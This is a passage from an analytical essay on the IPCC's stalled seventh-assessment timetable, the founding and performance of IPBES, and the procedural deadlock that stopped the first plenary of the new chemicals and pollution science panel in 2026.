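But the commitment is political, with no legal force, and it can be short-lived. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a special report on 1.5°C of warming. That December the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the convention's subsidiary body "welcome" the report, and would only agree to "note" it. They did not have to retract their approval of the summary to do this. Although approval makes it awkward for a government to dispute the findings, the government can still ignore them.

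That is still useful in a negotiation, where arguments over basic facts can take years. But it does not mean every government needs a veto. Agrawala proposed approving summaries by a large majority, so that one or two states could not hold up the rest, but he doubted that governments would give up a power they were used to. A majority vote would also weaken the defenders' case, because the outvoted states would be the ones whose agreement mattered most.

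### The timetable of the seventh assessment

Since 2024, governments have failed to reach the consensus needed to decide when to publish the three main reports of the seventh assessment. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on physical science, told Reuters that they normally settle such timetables in "a matter of minutes".

The date matters because the second global stocktake, in which the parties to the 2015 Paris Agreement review their collective progress, ends at a summit in November 2028. The working groups' chairs proposed to have all three reports approved by that September. Many developed countries, the small island states and the Least Developed Countries (a negotiating group of the world's poorest states) want them in time for the summit, according to Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026). Saudi Arabia, Russia,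 India, China and Kenya want more time.

A meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026 was the sixth in a row to fail. It did reduce the choices to four, which Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, sets out for the Third World Network, an advocacy group based in the global South:

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Limiting warming |
|---|---|---|---|
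| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Bomzan also notes that the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028. Only the physical science report would appear by then under any of the options. Even on the fastest schedule, the other two would come out after the technical work ends and just before ministers meet.

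Those who want more time argue that rushing the reports excludes poorer countries. Researchers there struggle to publish in time for the reports to include their work, and IPCC authors are unpaid. Joyce Kimutai, who represents Kenya, told Reuters that a very quick process "wouldn't be inclusive". Russia's economy ministry objected that tying the reports to UN negotiations would endanger the IPCC's independence. But Lisa Schipper, an IPCC editor, believes that some countries are using the debate as a "stalling tactic".

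Both things can be true of different countries. Kenya has no obvious interest in hiding the science, and the shortage of time and money is real. But the states with the fewest resources have mostly asked for the earlier dates, so it is hard to believe that inclusion is the large oil exporters' main motive. According to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026), Zambia argued in Addis Ababa that the IPCC could meet the 2028 date and still include developing countries if it avoided overlapping reviews and gave more support.

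The deadlock has been hard on small delegations. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that some members with limited resources skipped the March 2026 meeting in Bangkok because the timetable was not on the provisional agenda. In Addis Ababa, delegates from some vulnerable countries needed to leave at the scheduled end of the talks, but the talks ran over.

The Addis Ababa meeting also failed to agree a budget, which left the IPCC with what Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) called a "serious funding crisis". Governments resumed the session online and agreed the 2027 budget on 4 December. They put off the timetable until their next in-person meeting, in Singapore in March 2027, as Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reported.

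The IPCC announced in a press release that work on all planned reports could continue. Vautard called this "optimistic", even "misleading", because the work would go on under very difficult conditions. The deal left out money for some of the meetings needed to prepare the main reports, according to UA.News' *Климатическая группа ООН отложила финансирование ключевых встреч* (2026), citing Climate Home News. The delay may already have ruled out publishing all the reports by the end of 2028, since the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, warned in April that this would require a decision before the end of 2026.

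### The United States leaves

The United States, which had done most to make the panel intergovernmental, is no longer taking part. Dawn's *Nations fail to break deadlock on UN climate report timing* reported that American envoys stayed away from the plenary in Hangzhou, China, in early 2025. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies, including the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, IPBES. In October Reuters reported that the United States, which it described as the IPCC's biggest funder, had quit the panel in January.

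American scientists can still write for the IPCC, since organisations as well as governments may nominate authors. The lost money will be harder to replace, because the IPCC depends on donations. Since American officials will not take part in approving the next summaries, they will not be able to soften them, but a later American government that wants to dispute a finding will not have to explain why its own delegates agreed to it.

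## The biodiversity platform and the objection that it would duplicate existing bodies

The IPCC's founders had no climate treaty to work around. When governments began to discuss a similar panel for biodiversity, several treaties already existed, and the broadest of them, the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), had its own scientific body. Other organisations had published large assessments. Supporters of a new panel spent seven years answering the objection that it would repeat all this work. They began at a conference in Paris in January 2005 and finished in Panama City in April 2012, where governments founded IPBES, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services. (Ecosystem services are the benefits people get from nature, such as pollination and clean water.)

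### From Paris to Nairobi

The Paris conference launched a proposal for an international mechanism of scientific expertise on biodiversity, with the support of the French president, Jacques Chirac. A steering committee gathered case studies and held six regional consultations, where views differed widely. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 5–9 October 2009* (2009), participants at the Asian meeting wanted an independent intergovernmental panel to serve five treaties, those at the Pacific meeting wanted a body driven by civil society, and those at the European meeting discussed a "network of networks". The committee finished its work in November 2007 without recommending a new institution, but it asked governments to keep considering the idea and invited UNEP to convene a meeting.

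The campaign also grew out of the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, in which more than 1,360 experts studied the state of the world's ecosystems between 2001 and 2005. Supporters wanted a permanent successor, but sceptics could cite the project as proof that a large scientific assessment did not need a standing panel.

At a meeting in Putrajaya, Malaysia, in November 2008, governments agreed to keep exploring whether to create a biodiversity platform and asked UNEP to analyze the gaps in existing arrangements.

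### How the gap analysis changed the argument

UNEP invited governments and organisations to comment on a preliminary version of the analysis, and presented the final version in Nairobi in October 2009. The analysis covered the existing links between science and policy on biodiversity and identified five needs, listed in CBD's *Report of the second ad hoc intergovernmental and multi-stakeholder meeting* (2010). Scientific advice had to be more independent. The organisations producing knowledge had to coordinate better, so that everyone could draw on a shared knowledge base. Governments needed regular and timely assessments, help in using the findings to make policy, and capacity building, particularly in developing countries.

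Delegates accepted the survey as a basis for discussion but thought it should include more on capacity-building work already under way and existing assessments at different scales. These omissions were serious because a new panel was especially likely to duplicate others' work in those two areas.

The list of needs made the meeting's debate more practical. For each need, the secretariat proposed two or three possible actions, typically ranging from strengthening existing bodies to creating a new one. The chair, Robert Watson, who had earlier chaired the IPCC, took delegates through them in turn. A country that thought a new panel unnecessary now had to say which existing body could do each job.

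When the meeting reached assessments, Colombia pointed to the CBD's Subsidiary Body on Scientific, Technical and Technological Advice, which it said already supplied scientific advice and assessments. But the members of that body, like those of its climate counterpart, are government delegates, so pointing to it was a weak answer to the demand for independence. Most delegates preferred a new mechanism for both assessments and independence, although the alternatives for independence included giving existing scientific bodies more money or rewriting their mandates.

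The treaties' own scientific bodies did not oppose the idea. Grenada, speaking for their chairs, supported a new mechanism as long as it did not replace the existing bodies. A representative of two committees under CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, expected such bodies to be among its most important clients. The secretariat of the Ramsar Convention on wetlands thought that assessments would make the bodies' advice more credible. This considerably weakened the objection, because the bodies it was supposed to protect saw the new mechanism as a possible supplier.

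Delegates agreed that no existing intergovernmental mechanism met all the scientific needs of the biodiversity treaties. This did not rule out that several mechanisms could meet those needs together, and delegates also accepted that strengthening the existing ones would close some of the gaps. They strongly supported a new body, but only where such strengthening was inadequate and only if the new body did not duplicate or replace the work of the treaties.

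The United States said it could not agree to a new body until its mandate and relationship to existing bodies were clear. Others also wanted more facts. UNEP responded with papers including *Analysis of capacity development for biodiversity and ecosystem services* (2010) and *Analysis of the assessment landscape for biodiversity and ecosystem services* (2010), which reviewed a selection of assessments for lessons about designing future ones.

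### The Busan outcome

In June 2010 governments met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed that they should establish the platform. Their text, the "Busan outcome", appears in UNEP's *Report of the third ad hoc intergovernmental and multi-stakeholder meeting* (2010). It turned the demand for independence into a principle for all the platform's work and the other four needs into functions. It also put limits on each function, most of which left room for other organisations:

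| Function | What the platform may do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Generating knowledge | Identify the information policymakers need and encourage scientists and funders to produce it | No research of its own |
| Assessment | Produce global, regional and thematic assessments, and subregional ones where necessary | Encourage support for national assessments instead of carrying them out |
| Policy support | Identify useful tools and methods, and promote their development | No policy-prescriptive advice |
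| Capacity building | Rank needs, support the most pressing and bring potential funders together | Direct support only for needs related to its own activities |

The outcome also includes a general clause that the platform should work with existing initiatives to "fill gaps and build upon their work, while avoiding duplication". The clause does not define duplication or specify who judges it, so in practice the plenary has to decide case by case. As the meeting adopted the text, one government representative still voiced concerns about it, and another supported him and wanted a deeper analysis before a platform was established.

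The General Assembly then asked UNEP to convene a plenary to settle the institutional details, which led to the meeting in Panama City. Like the IPCC, IPBES is separate from the treaties it informs. This made sense because it had at least seven treaties to serve, six on biodiversity and one on desertification. Placing it inside the CBD would have given that treaty much more control than the others. Canada had argued in Nairobi against placing the secretariat under any existing treaty.

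UNEP administers the IPBES secretariat, but IPBES is not a UN body and answers to its own plenary of member governments. IPBES's *Review of the effectiveness of the administrative and scientific functions* (2019), written by an external panel, found that even some of the officials governments had appointed to deal with IPBES were confused about its legal status.

### Requests, observers and partners

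Under the Busan outcome, governments can submit requests for the work programme, including requests that a treaty's governing body has decided to send. UN agencies can make suggestions, which the plenary should welcome. Companies, scientific organisations and campaign groups can also make suggestions, which the plenary takes into account "as appropriate". The plenary then decides which requests have priority.

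In January 2013, the first IPBES plenary adopted a procedure for handling requests and asked those who submit them to describe earlier work on the subject, the gaps that remain, and why IPBES is best placed to fill them. Each new topic therefore gets something like a small gap analysis.

The procedure protects IPBES from control by any single treaty, but it also gives the treaties limited influence once they have made a request. *Midterm review under the rolling work programme up to 2030* (Stott, Tshidada and colleagues, 2025), the second external review, reports that treaty bodies can, for example, comment on a planned assessment's scope and on drafts. They cannot instruct IPBES the way the Montreal Protocol's parties can instruct their panels.

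The chairs of the treaties' scientific bodies also attend meetings of the Multidisciplinary Expert Panel, which oversees IPBES's scientific work, as observers. Some delegates in Nairobi had wanted them to be members. As observers, they can warn of overlap early but cannot vote to prevent it.

In December 2013, the IPBES plenary approved a partnership arrangement with four UN agencies that had their own programmes in the field and might otherwise have competed with the platform. Each now does a part of the platform's work that suits it. UNEP hosts the secretariat, and its conservation monitoring centre runs the technical unit on policy support. UNESCO hosts the unit on indigenous and local knowledge. The UN Development Programme runs a network that helps countries use the findings, and the Food and Agriculture Organization connects the platform to farming, forestry and fisheries.

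Dividing the work has not guaranteed close cooperation. In 2019 the first external review found the agencies' potential value "significantly underutilized, or even poorly understood, by all parties". In 2025 Stott and colleagues described the agencies' contributions as essential but still heard calls for better coordination. They also heard that UNEP's administrative systems delayed purchasing and recruitment and raised the secretariat's costs.

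The complaints that Stott and colleagues collected suggest that the treaties' main difficulty has been using IPBES's assessments, rather than the duplication its founders had worried about. The assessments often follow IPBES's own concepts and timetable, so some need "translation" before a treaty can apply them, and some appear at the wrong point in its cycle of decisions. This evidence is clearly biased, since it comes largely from people who work with IPBES, who are less likely than outsiders to think it redundant. But the CBD's behaviour supports the same conclusion. Its scientific body, which Colombia had thought sufficient, has formal procedures for considering what IPBES produces. It also had the platform's work programme on the agenda of its 2025 meeting, according to *European expert meeting in preparation of SBSTTA-27* (Kümper-Schlake, Thormann and Trapp, 2025).

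### What developing countries asked for and obtained

Developing countries wanted the platform to build capacity as well as produce reports. In Nairobi, the Latin American and Caribbean countries proposed capacity building and assessment as its two pillars. They submitted a proposal to widen access to information about biodiversity and to train more scientists in developing countries. The African and Asian groups wanted a permanent working group on capacity building.

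Many delegates supported the proposal, but most stressed that the platform should encourage capacity building by others and not duplicate it. The EU, Senegal and Turkmenistan also opposed giving it operational responsibilities. The argument about duplication, which began as an objection to the whole platform, thus helped narrow the function that developing countries cared about most. They won capacity building as one of the four functions, but with direct support promised only for needs related to the platform's activities.

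Some of these countries were also uneasy about the phrase "scientific independence". Malaysia, Iran and Brazil asked who would determine it. Brazil objected to describing the platform as detached from politics, because the treaties' demands were supposed to drive its work. Watson replied that the IPCC was detached from the climate convention but responsive to it. The Busan outcome settled the matter. It tied independence to peer review and open procedures and left governments in charge of priorities.

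Representation was a clearer success. Delegates had disagreed about whether scientists should run the platform's executive body, as at the IPCC, or advise an administrative bureau through a separate panel. Malaysia suggested a panel of 20 to 30 experts. The founders created both a bureau and an expert panel, and gave the panel 25 members, five from each of the UN's five regions. Fifteen seats therefore go to Africa, Asia and the Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean, regions that consist mostly of developing countries.

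Brazil and several others had also asked for attention to the knowledge of indigenous peoples and local communities, who often know an ecosystem in detail without having published on it. The agreement reached in Busan required the platform to recognise and respect this knowledge, and to use sources outside the peer-reviewed literature where appropriate. For countries with many species but few journals, this partly addressed the bias in published research.

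Several representatives in Busan wanted the platform's secretariat in a developing country or one exceptionally rich in species. Brazil, India and Kenya offered to host it, but governments chose Bonn. Germany has since given the secretariat in-kind support that a poorer host would have found harder to match.

### Delivery

By the time of its first external review, IPBES had 131 member countries and had completed seven assessments, with a global one close to approval. The reviewers praised this output but found that assessments had received more money and staff time than the other three functions. Policy support had been the least successful function. Capacity building had produced a good fellowship programme for early-career researchers, but broader efforts had lagged.

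Stott and colleagues found a similar imbalance in 2025. Capacity building still tended to serve the assessments, for example by training their authors, while governments got less help to take part in plenaries or apply the results at home. This is consistent with the limit set at Busan but falls well short of the second pillar that Latin American countries had proposed.

The equal division of seats has not removed regional imbalance from the rest of IPBES's work. The 2025 review reports a perception that imbalances persist in the choice of experts, with developing countries often less well represented. In its survey, 78 per cent of respondents agreed that IPBES treated different knowledge systems in a balanced way and involved different regions, but only about 60 per cent thought that it chose experts in a transparent, balanced and inclusive way. These figures are rough, because the survey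 had 195 valid responses, few of them from Pacific island states. They may well be too favourable, since people whom IPBES has failed to reach are unlikely to answer the survey.

Regional quotas also led governments to nominate people who were balanced by region but not by discipline, a problem the first review had found. In 2025, 24 of the 25 members of the expert panel had a background in natural science, although the Busan meeting had called for the social sciences too. Eight members were women.

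IPBES has done better at including indigenous and local knowledge in its assessments than in its own bodies. It holds workshops with communities and pays for participants from eligible countries to attend. Stott and colleagues call this work a major success, and 89 per cent of respondents agreed that IPBES recognised and respected such knowledge. But only two members of the expert panel had expertise in this knowledge, and no representative of indigenous peoples or local communities had yet served on the panel or as a fellow.

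The first review found some duplication inside IPBES itself, because the duties of its two governing bodies, the bureau and the expert panel, overlapped. It called the division between them cumbersome and of little value. IPBES has since separated their functions more clearly, but the second review found that bureau members still expected to work on scientific matters and that the boundary still caused misunderstandings.

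There is reasonable evidence that governments have used the assessments. The global assessment's account of what drives biodiversity loss informed the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, the targets that the CBD's parties adopted in 2022. Another assessment prompted the EU to update its list of invasive species. IPBES keeps a database of such cases, which had 617 entries by October 2025. Governments and others report these cases voluntarily, so the total shows that people use the work but doesn't measure how much difference it makes.

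The most immediate threat to IPBES is a lack of money. It spends $7–8 million a year. Its income in recent years has been between $4 million and $7 million, and Stott and colleagues expected it to stay near the lower figure. They expected the resulting shortfall of $3–4 million a year to use up its reserve of about $10 million by about 2028. They made this forecast before the United States ordered its own withdrawal from IPBES in January 2026.

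Only about 20 IPBES members contribute money regularly. This narrow base was predictable, since the Latin American and Caribbean group had warned in Nairobi that its members could not afford to fund the platform. IPBES also limits earmarking, which deters some donors. Partner institutions meet about half the costs of the technical support units, and experts work unpaid. These contributions have let IPBES do a great deal on a small budget, but they leave it dependent on organisations that can withdraw their support.

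If the funding gap remains, IPBES may have to delay assessments, produce fewer of them or hold fewer meetings in person. Fewer in-person meetings would probably hurt poorer countries most. Small delegations already struggle when plenaries negotiate two summaries at once, and some regions have poor internet connections. The second review therefore recommended that governments protect money for equitable participation when they set the budget.

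### Working with the climate panel

Climate change damages ecosystems, and so can measures against it, such as planting a single fast-growing tree species over natural grassland to store carbon. Neither IPBES nor the IPCC can cover this subject well alone. Yet a joint assessment would need agreement from both plenaries, which have separate mandates, schedules and rules for approving reports.

The panels took the quicker route of co-sponsoring a workshop of scientists, whose report they published in 2021. This let them address the subject together without negotiating a joint assessment, but it meant the report lacked government approval. It carries a notice that neither plenary had reviewed, endorsed or approved it. When the IPBES plenary discussed the workshop that year, it thanked the organisers but neither welcomed the report nor took note of it. Scientists and officials can still use the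 report, but a government that dislikes its findings can correctly say that it never agreed to them.

The CBD's parties have since called for closer collaboration between IPBES and the IPCC. In December 2024 the IPBES plenary asked its bureau and executive secretary to explore the options further. The IPCC has acknowledged that it needs clearer procedures for working with IPBES.

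## The chemicals and pollution panel, founded in 2025 and still without full rules

On 20 June 2025 governments founded the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Panel on Chemicals, Waste and Pollution (ISP-CWP), a counterpart to the IPCC and IPBES. By November 2026 it had a chair and most of its bureau, but no rules of procedure, work programme or permanent home. Its founders could create the panel only by postponing several disputes, which then dominated its first plenary.

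### A field of specialised bodies

Four treaties already covered parts of the panel's subject. The Basel Convention (1989) deals with hazardous waste that crosses borders, the Rotterdam Convention (1998) with trade in hazardous chemicals and pesticides, and the Minamata Convention (2013) with mercury. The Stockholm Convention (2001) covers persistent organic pollutants, which last for years in the environment and build up in living things. The Stockholm and Rotterdam conventions each have an expert committee that reviews chemicals for possible listing under the treaty.

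Other bodies also advised on chemicals, including the ozone panels and the scientific committees of the World Health Organization (WHO). In *Relationships with relevant key stakeholders* (2023), the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) reviewed eleven existing sources of scientific advice to learn how a new panel might work with outsiders. One was the OECD, whose online portal gathers data on chemicals from many organisations.

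Yet these bodies left a large gap. Companies sell some 350,000 chemicals and mixtures, most of which have little or no safety data. The survey by Wang and colleagues, which UNEP circulated to governments, had found that only some of the bodies had a mandate to look for new problems. This gave supporters of a panel a good answer to the charge of duplication, because a panel that searched for neglected problems would mostly do work that nobody else did.

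Alexander-White and Welton (2025), in *A new intergovernmental science-policy panel on chemicals, waste and pollution (ISP-CWP)*, trace the complaint to 2005, when Viveka Bohn, a Swedish ambassador, raised it in talks on a voluntary UN programme for chemicals. In 2020 Robert Watson, who had chaired the Nairobi talks on the biodiversity platform, presented a report on the options. Alexander-White and Welton represented Britain's Royal Society of Chemistry in the negotiations that followed. They report that the scientists the society consulted overwhelmingly wanted an independent panel like the IPCC and IPBES.

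### From resolution to founding

On 2 March 2022 the UN Environment Assembly, UNEP's governing body, decided in resolution 5/8 that there should be a panel. Supporters of IPBES had needed more than five years to get that far. After the resolution, governments that doubted the need for a panel could only argue about its design, which the assembly left to a working group open to all governments. The assembly hoped the group would finish by the end of 2024. It told the group to propose functions that respected the mandates of existing treaties and organisations, "avoiding overlap and duplication of work", as UNEP quotes the resolution.

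The group first met in Nairobi in October 2022, mainly to organise its work. In Bangkok in early 2023, delegates discussed the panel's scope and agreed to add capacity building to its functions. A meeting in Nairobi in December 2023 produced six working papers. Governments expected to finish in Geneva in June 2024, but Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–21 June 2024* (2024) recounts that they could not agree on the founding document. They sent their drafts to a resumed session and missed the deadline.

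The resumed session opened in Punta del Este, Uruguay, on 15 June 2025. So much was still unresolved by Wednesday evening that the chair, Gudi Alkemade of the Netherlands, set up an informal group. The group worked through the night and brought a package of compromises to the plenary on Thursday. A separate intergovernmental meeting adopted the package on Friday. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 15–20 June 2025* (2025) describes the negotiations in detail.

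The governments adopted the founding document with some unagreed text still in brackets. UNEP's executive director, Inger Andersen, had assured them that there were precedents for this, but the bracketed text included part of the panel's objective. All accepted that the panel should contribute to the sound management of chemicals and waste and to preventing pollution, but some did not accept the phrase "for the protection of human health and the environment". One delegate wondered what other purpose the panel could have. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the phrase would bring health officials into environmental debates and put more pressure on the petrochemical industry to account for its effects.

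### Five functions and a principle against overlap

The founding document gives the panel five functions:

- scanning the horizon for issues that policymakers should know about, and proposing evidence-based options for dealing with them;
- assessing current issues, especially those that matter to developing countries, and identifying options for these too;
- providing up-to-date information, pointing out gaps in research and explaining findings to different audiences;
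- helping countries share information;
- building capacity as part of all its other work.

Pavoncello, Marzeddu and colleagues (2026) write in *From Launch to Legacy* that the panel's horizon scanning is new compared with the IPCC and IPBES. They warn that prioritising new issues involves value judgements about risk, economic effects and what regulators can realistically do. Horizon scanning may therefore be one of the panel's most political functions, as well as its best answer to the charge of duplication.

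The panel's help with sharing information could matter more for chemicals and pollution than in other fields. Chabason (2025), in *Creation of a science-policy panel on chemicals, waste and pollution*, notes that manufacturers often hold the key data on how toxic a substance is. A government without a large regulator has few ways to get such data, and the panel cannot make companies disclose it.

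"Avoiding overlap and duplication of work" is one of the panel's operating principles, and it is easy to apply to horizon scanning but harder to apply to assessments. If the panel assessed a group of persistent pollutants that the Stockholm committee was also reviewing, the two would read much of the same research. The committee would be advising on whether to list the chemicals under one treaty, while the panel would be writing for all governments, including those that might act without a treaty. Whether the panel's assessment would duplicate the committee's review depends on whom one thinks the work is for.

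The chemicals panel has no agreed equivalent of the small gap analysis that IPBES asks for with each request. The founding meeting sent the draft procedure for setting the work programme to the first plenary still in brackets, which mark text not yet agreed.

UNEP's 2023 paper had also pointed to IPBES's formal partnerships with UN agencies and treaty secretariats. An external review of IPBES had found that the Convention on Biological Diversity, which had a well-established partnership with it, stood out among the treaties for its use of IPBES's work. UNEP warned that such agreements take time, since each partner's governing body may have to approve them and these bodies meet on different schedules.

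In Punta del Este, some governments saw partnerships as the panel's entire purpose, while others wanted it to work independently, without interference from other organisations. Delegates dropped the word "strategic" from the heading on partnerships and agreed that the first plenary would ask the secretariat for a proposal. Governments had written the principle against duplication into the founding document but postponed the arrangements for carrying it out.

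### What the founders traded

Some governments feared interference from the WHO. It would have been a natural partner, since much of the case against a pollutant usually rests on what it does to people. But governments at the 2024 session had failed to agree on a formal role for it. A year later, some still insisted that UNEP alone should provide the secretariat, while others wanted to leave room for the WHO and other organisations to help.

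Under the final text, UNEP will provide the secretariat, which will sit in one place chosen from governments' offers. The secretariat may propose partnerships, so the WHO could still become a partner. The WHO's representative told the founding meeting that it was ready to discuss how it could support the panel. Chabason listed the WHO's role among the unfinished matters and hoped it would be substantial.

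A single agency makes management clearer. But without a formal channel to the WHO, the panel cannot as easily find out what WHO scientists are working on, so the governments that limited the WHO's involvement made duplication more likely.

Delegates also argued at length about the Interdisciplinary Expert Committee, the panel's main scientific body. The committee will help define the scope of the panel's reports and choose the experts who write them. Some governments wanted to keep campaign groups and companies out of its meetings to protect the scientists from vested interests. Others replied that outside experts would help countries with few of their own. One delegate noted that the Stockholm Convention's review committee routinely admits observers. Someone then suggested letting all the panel's member governments observe the committee, but opponents said this would politicise it more than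 anything else.

The resulting text, which Alexander-White and Welton quote, lets the committee's chair invite representatives of the IPCC and IPBES. It does not name the treaties' review committees, although their subjects are much closer to the panel's. It leaves the procedure for other observers to the plenary. Alexander-White and Welton are not neutral, because they want wide access for scientific societies such as their own. But they make a fair point that a committee of 30 or 40 people cannot cover a field that runs from toxicology to waste engineering and the economics of plastics, so it will need outside help.

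The founders had a smaller dispute about who should sit on the committee. Many thought that a "science-policy" panel needed members who knew policy as well as science. Several others thought that policy should be left to the plenary. They settled on "socioeconomic" expertise, which clearly includes economists but may not include former regulators.

The most consequential compromise was about how the panel would make decisions. Some governments wanted to allow a vote on matters of substance if all efforts at consensus failed, so that one country could not hold up the rest. Many rejected this, and one argued that voting on science would destroy the panel's legitimacy. Delegates also disagreed over whether the panel should "find" or "ensure" consensus, and chose "upholding" it. They agreed on three of the draft rules of procedure: rule 35 requires consensus on matters of substance, rule 36 allows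 votes on procedure, and rule 49 requires consensus to amend the rules. Earth Negotiations Bulletin warned at the time that the loss of a voting option "may come back to haunt delegates". Some campaign groups had the same worry, according to Chabason.

### What developing countries asked for

Developing countries came to Punta del Este wanting decisions by consensus, equal representation, capacity building at the centre of the panel's work, and money without conditions. African countries also wanted the secretariat in Nairobi, where UNEP has its headquarters. They did well on paper:

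| Demand | What the founding document provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Equal seats on the expert committee | The same number of members from each of the UN's five regions | How many |
| Capacity building as a core task | A place in every function, guided by priorities that governments and others identify | Staff and money |
| Money without conditions | A trust fund with no earmarking for specific activities, unless the plenary decides otherwise | Rules for the exceptions |
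| A secretariat in Nairobi | A secretariat provided by UNEP | The location |

The panel's promise on capacity building goes further than the one developing countries got from IPBES, which directly supports only needs related to its own activities. Egypt wanted capacity building to have priority, and South Africa called it the panel's main function. Pavoncello and colleagues think the task may include technical assistance and technology transfer. They add that including capacity building in every function could overstretch the panel and make it dependent on steady funding. That funding is not assured, because all contributions to the trust fund are voluntary. Iran told the founding meeting that countries like it would need financial support even to assess the risks of chemicals and waste.

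Earmarking divided donors and recipients more sharply. Some developing countries were determined to stop richer ones from steering the panel by paying only for the topics they cared about. Donors replied that their own budget rules often require them to specify what their money is for. Many delegates on both sides cited IPBES's experience. The African group accepted the compromise, which lets the plenary approve exceptions.

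This compromise gives developing countries good protection. They make up most of the plenary, and any one of them can block an exception if the plenary treats it as a matter of substance. But donors that cannot give money freely may give less. That would affect capacity building most, because it brings donors less attention than a report does.

### Why the first plenary could not get started

The plenary met in Geneva from 2 to 6 February 2026. The panel had 127 members by then, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 2 February 2026* (2026), and more than 700 people attended. Participants expected at least to elect a chair and bureau, adopt rules of procedure, choose a home for the secretariat, set up the trust fund and agree on work to do before the next session. By the end of the week they had elected a chair and 80 per cent of the bureau, but had done none of the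 rest. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 February 2026* (2026) describes how this happened.

The panel began with no rules in force. The draft from Punta del Este was full of brackets marking text not yet agreed, except in the rules on decisions. In its planning note for the session, UNEP suggested using the Environment Assembly's rules, as the founding meeting had done in June without objection. Some members refused, arguing that the panel was an independent body and should finish its own rules before doing anything else.

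After a long debate on the Monday, members agreed to borrow one rule, on elections, and use it only to choose the chair. They elected Osvaldo Álvarez Pérez of Chile, the only candidate.

The next obstacle was a dispute over a seat on the bureau. On the Wednesday, members used the same borrowed rule to fill the seats of four regions, each of which had nominated as many candidates as it had seats. Eastern Europe had nominated more candidates than it had seats. The assembly's rules would have let the plenary decide by a vote, but Russia firmly opposed a vote that its candidate might lose. From then on, adopting those rules in full would also have meant allowing that vote.

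That left the panel's own draft, which a working group read through for the first time by the Tuesday. By Friday the group had agreed on only 12 of the 50 rules. Some disputes were about how the panel would work, such as how often the plenary should meet and whether it could meet in private. Others were over proposals that were harder to justify. One would have required heads of state or foreign ministers to sign delegates' credentials unless an appropriate national authority did so, and another would have required two-thirds of the members to agree before an observer could speak. The group never got to the detailed rules for the expert committee, which will have the most effect on how independent the science is.

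On the Thursday, Colombia moved to apply the assembly's rules for the rest of that session only, to give the meeting a legal basis for decisions. Members had already been discussing this idea, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 5 February 2026* (2026). Many members supported the motion, but Saudi Arabia opposed it on behalf of the Asia-Pacific region, with support from Russia, Brazil, Argentina, Mauritius and others.

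Colombia wanted a vote if its motion met opposition, and cited the decision-making rules that governments had agreed in Uruguay. But the plenary had not adopted the draft containing those rules. Even if they applied, a supporter could call the motion procedural, which rule 36 would put to a vote, while an opponent could say that choosing an entire rulebook was substantive and needed consensus. No higher rule existed to settle the question. When the chair ruled that the plenary would consider the motion, several countries raised points of order, and delegates disagreed about whether points of order were possible without rules. Russia, Saudi Arabia and Egypt questioned the chair's mandate. After two rounds of informal talks failed, Colombia suspended its motion.

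The same dispute blocked the trust fund. Members had already agreed on a paragraph tying the fund to the founding document. When they asked how the money would be managed, the secretariat explained that UNEP's rules would apply. Some delegations rejected this, citing the promise that contributions would come without conditions. The chair then proposed a one-paragraph decision that would only create the fund. Russia, Saudi Arabia and India still refused, because the plenary would have had to adopt even that decision under the assembly's rules.

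Without rules, the chair had no agreed power to open the meeting formally, so the plenary could not adopt an agenda. On the Friday evening, some delegates asked how to close a meeting that had never formally opened. The United States called the time until the next meeting "an extended coffee break". The chair adjourned at 8:44 pm, without a report or a date for resuming.

Earth Negotiations Bulletin could not tell whether geopolitics, economic interests or a wish to suppress pollution science was to blame. The disputed seat explains Russia's conduct well enough, but not why countries from other regions, such as Brazil and Mauritius, also opposed the motion. They may have believed that a new body should not start under another body's rules. That position is reasonable if one expects to finish the panel's own rules soon, but by Thursday there was little reason to expect that.

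The founders could have prevented much of this by stating in the founding document that the assembly's rules would apply until the panel adopted its own. Without that provision, a government could delay the panel by withholding agreement on the rules, without disputing any science. IPEN, a network of groups that campaign against toxic chemicals, complained in *Science-Policy Panel Talks Close, with Little Talk of Science or Policy* (2026) that the week had gone almost entirely on procedure.

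### Nairobi or Geneva

Kenya and Switzerland both want to host the secretariat. Each made a practical case, but their underlying disagreement was about how the panel should relate to other bodies in its field.

UNEP and the panel's interim secretariat are already in Nairobi. Kenya could promise lower costs, which matter more than usual while the UN is short of money. Choosing Nairobi would also put the panel's staff in a developing country, whereas IPBES's staff are in Bonn.

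Switzerland's case was that Geneva already hosts the secretariats of the main chemicals treaties and of the Global Framework on Chemicals, a voluntary agreement from 2023, as well as the WHO. Supporters argued that being close to them would make the panel's work more relevant and help it avoid duplication. The staff would hear early what a treaty committee was planning and could borrow its experts. Geneva would also bring the panel nearer to the WHO, which governments had declined to give a formal role. Regardless of rent, a government that wanted the panel to stand alone therefore had a reason to prefer Nairobi.

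Avoiding duplication is a reason to put the panel's staff in the same city as related bodies, but a weaker one than supporters suggest. Staff who work near each other coordinate more easily, but the plenary decides what the panel will study, and a clear procedure for checking earlier work would prevent more overlap than a shared city would. Coordination also depends on when the plenary meets. Members who wanted annual plenaries said these would let the panel fit its work to the treaties' own meetings. Others preferred a meeting every two years, as several of the treaties have, to leave more time for work in between.

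Members had no agreed way to choose between the two cities. One member proposed a rule to decide the location by simple majority, but others opposed it. If consensus is required, supporters of either city can block the other. In the last hours of the February meeting, Kenya tried to secure at least the resumed session for Nairobi, but the plenary left the date and place to the bureau.

### Bangkok and the resumed session

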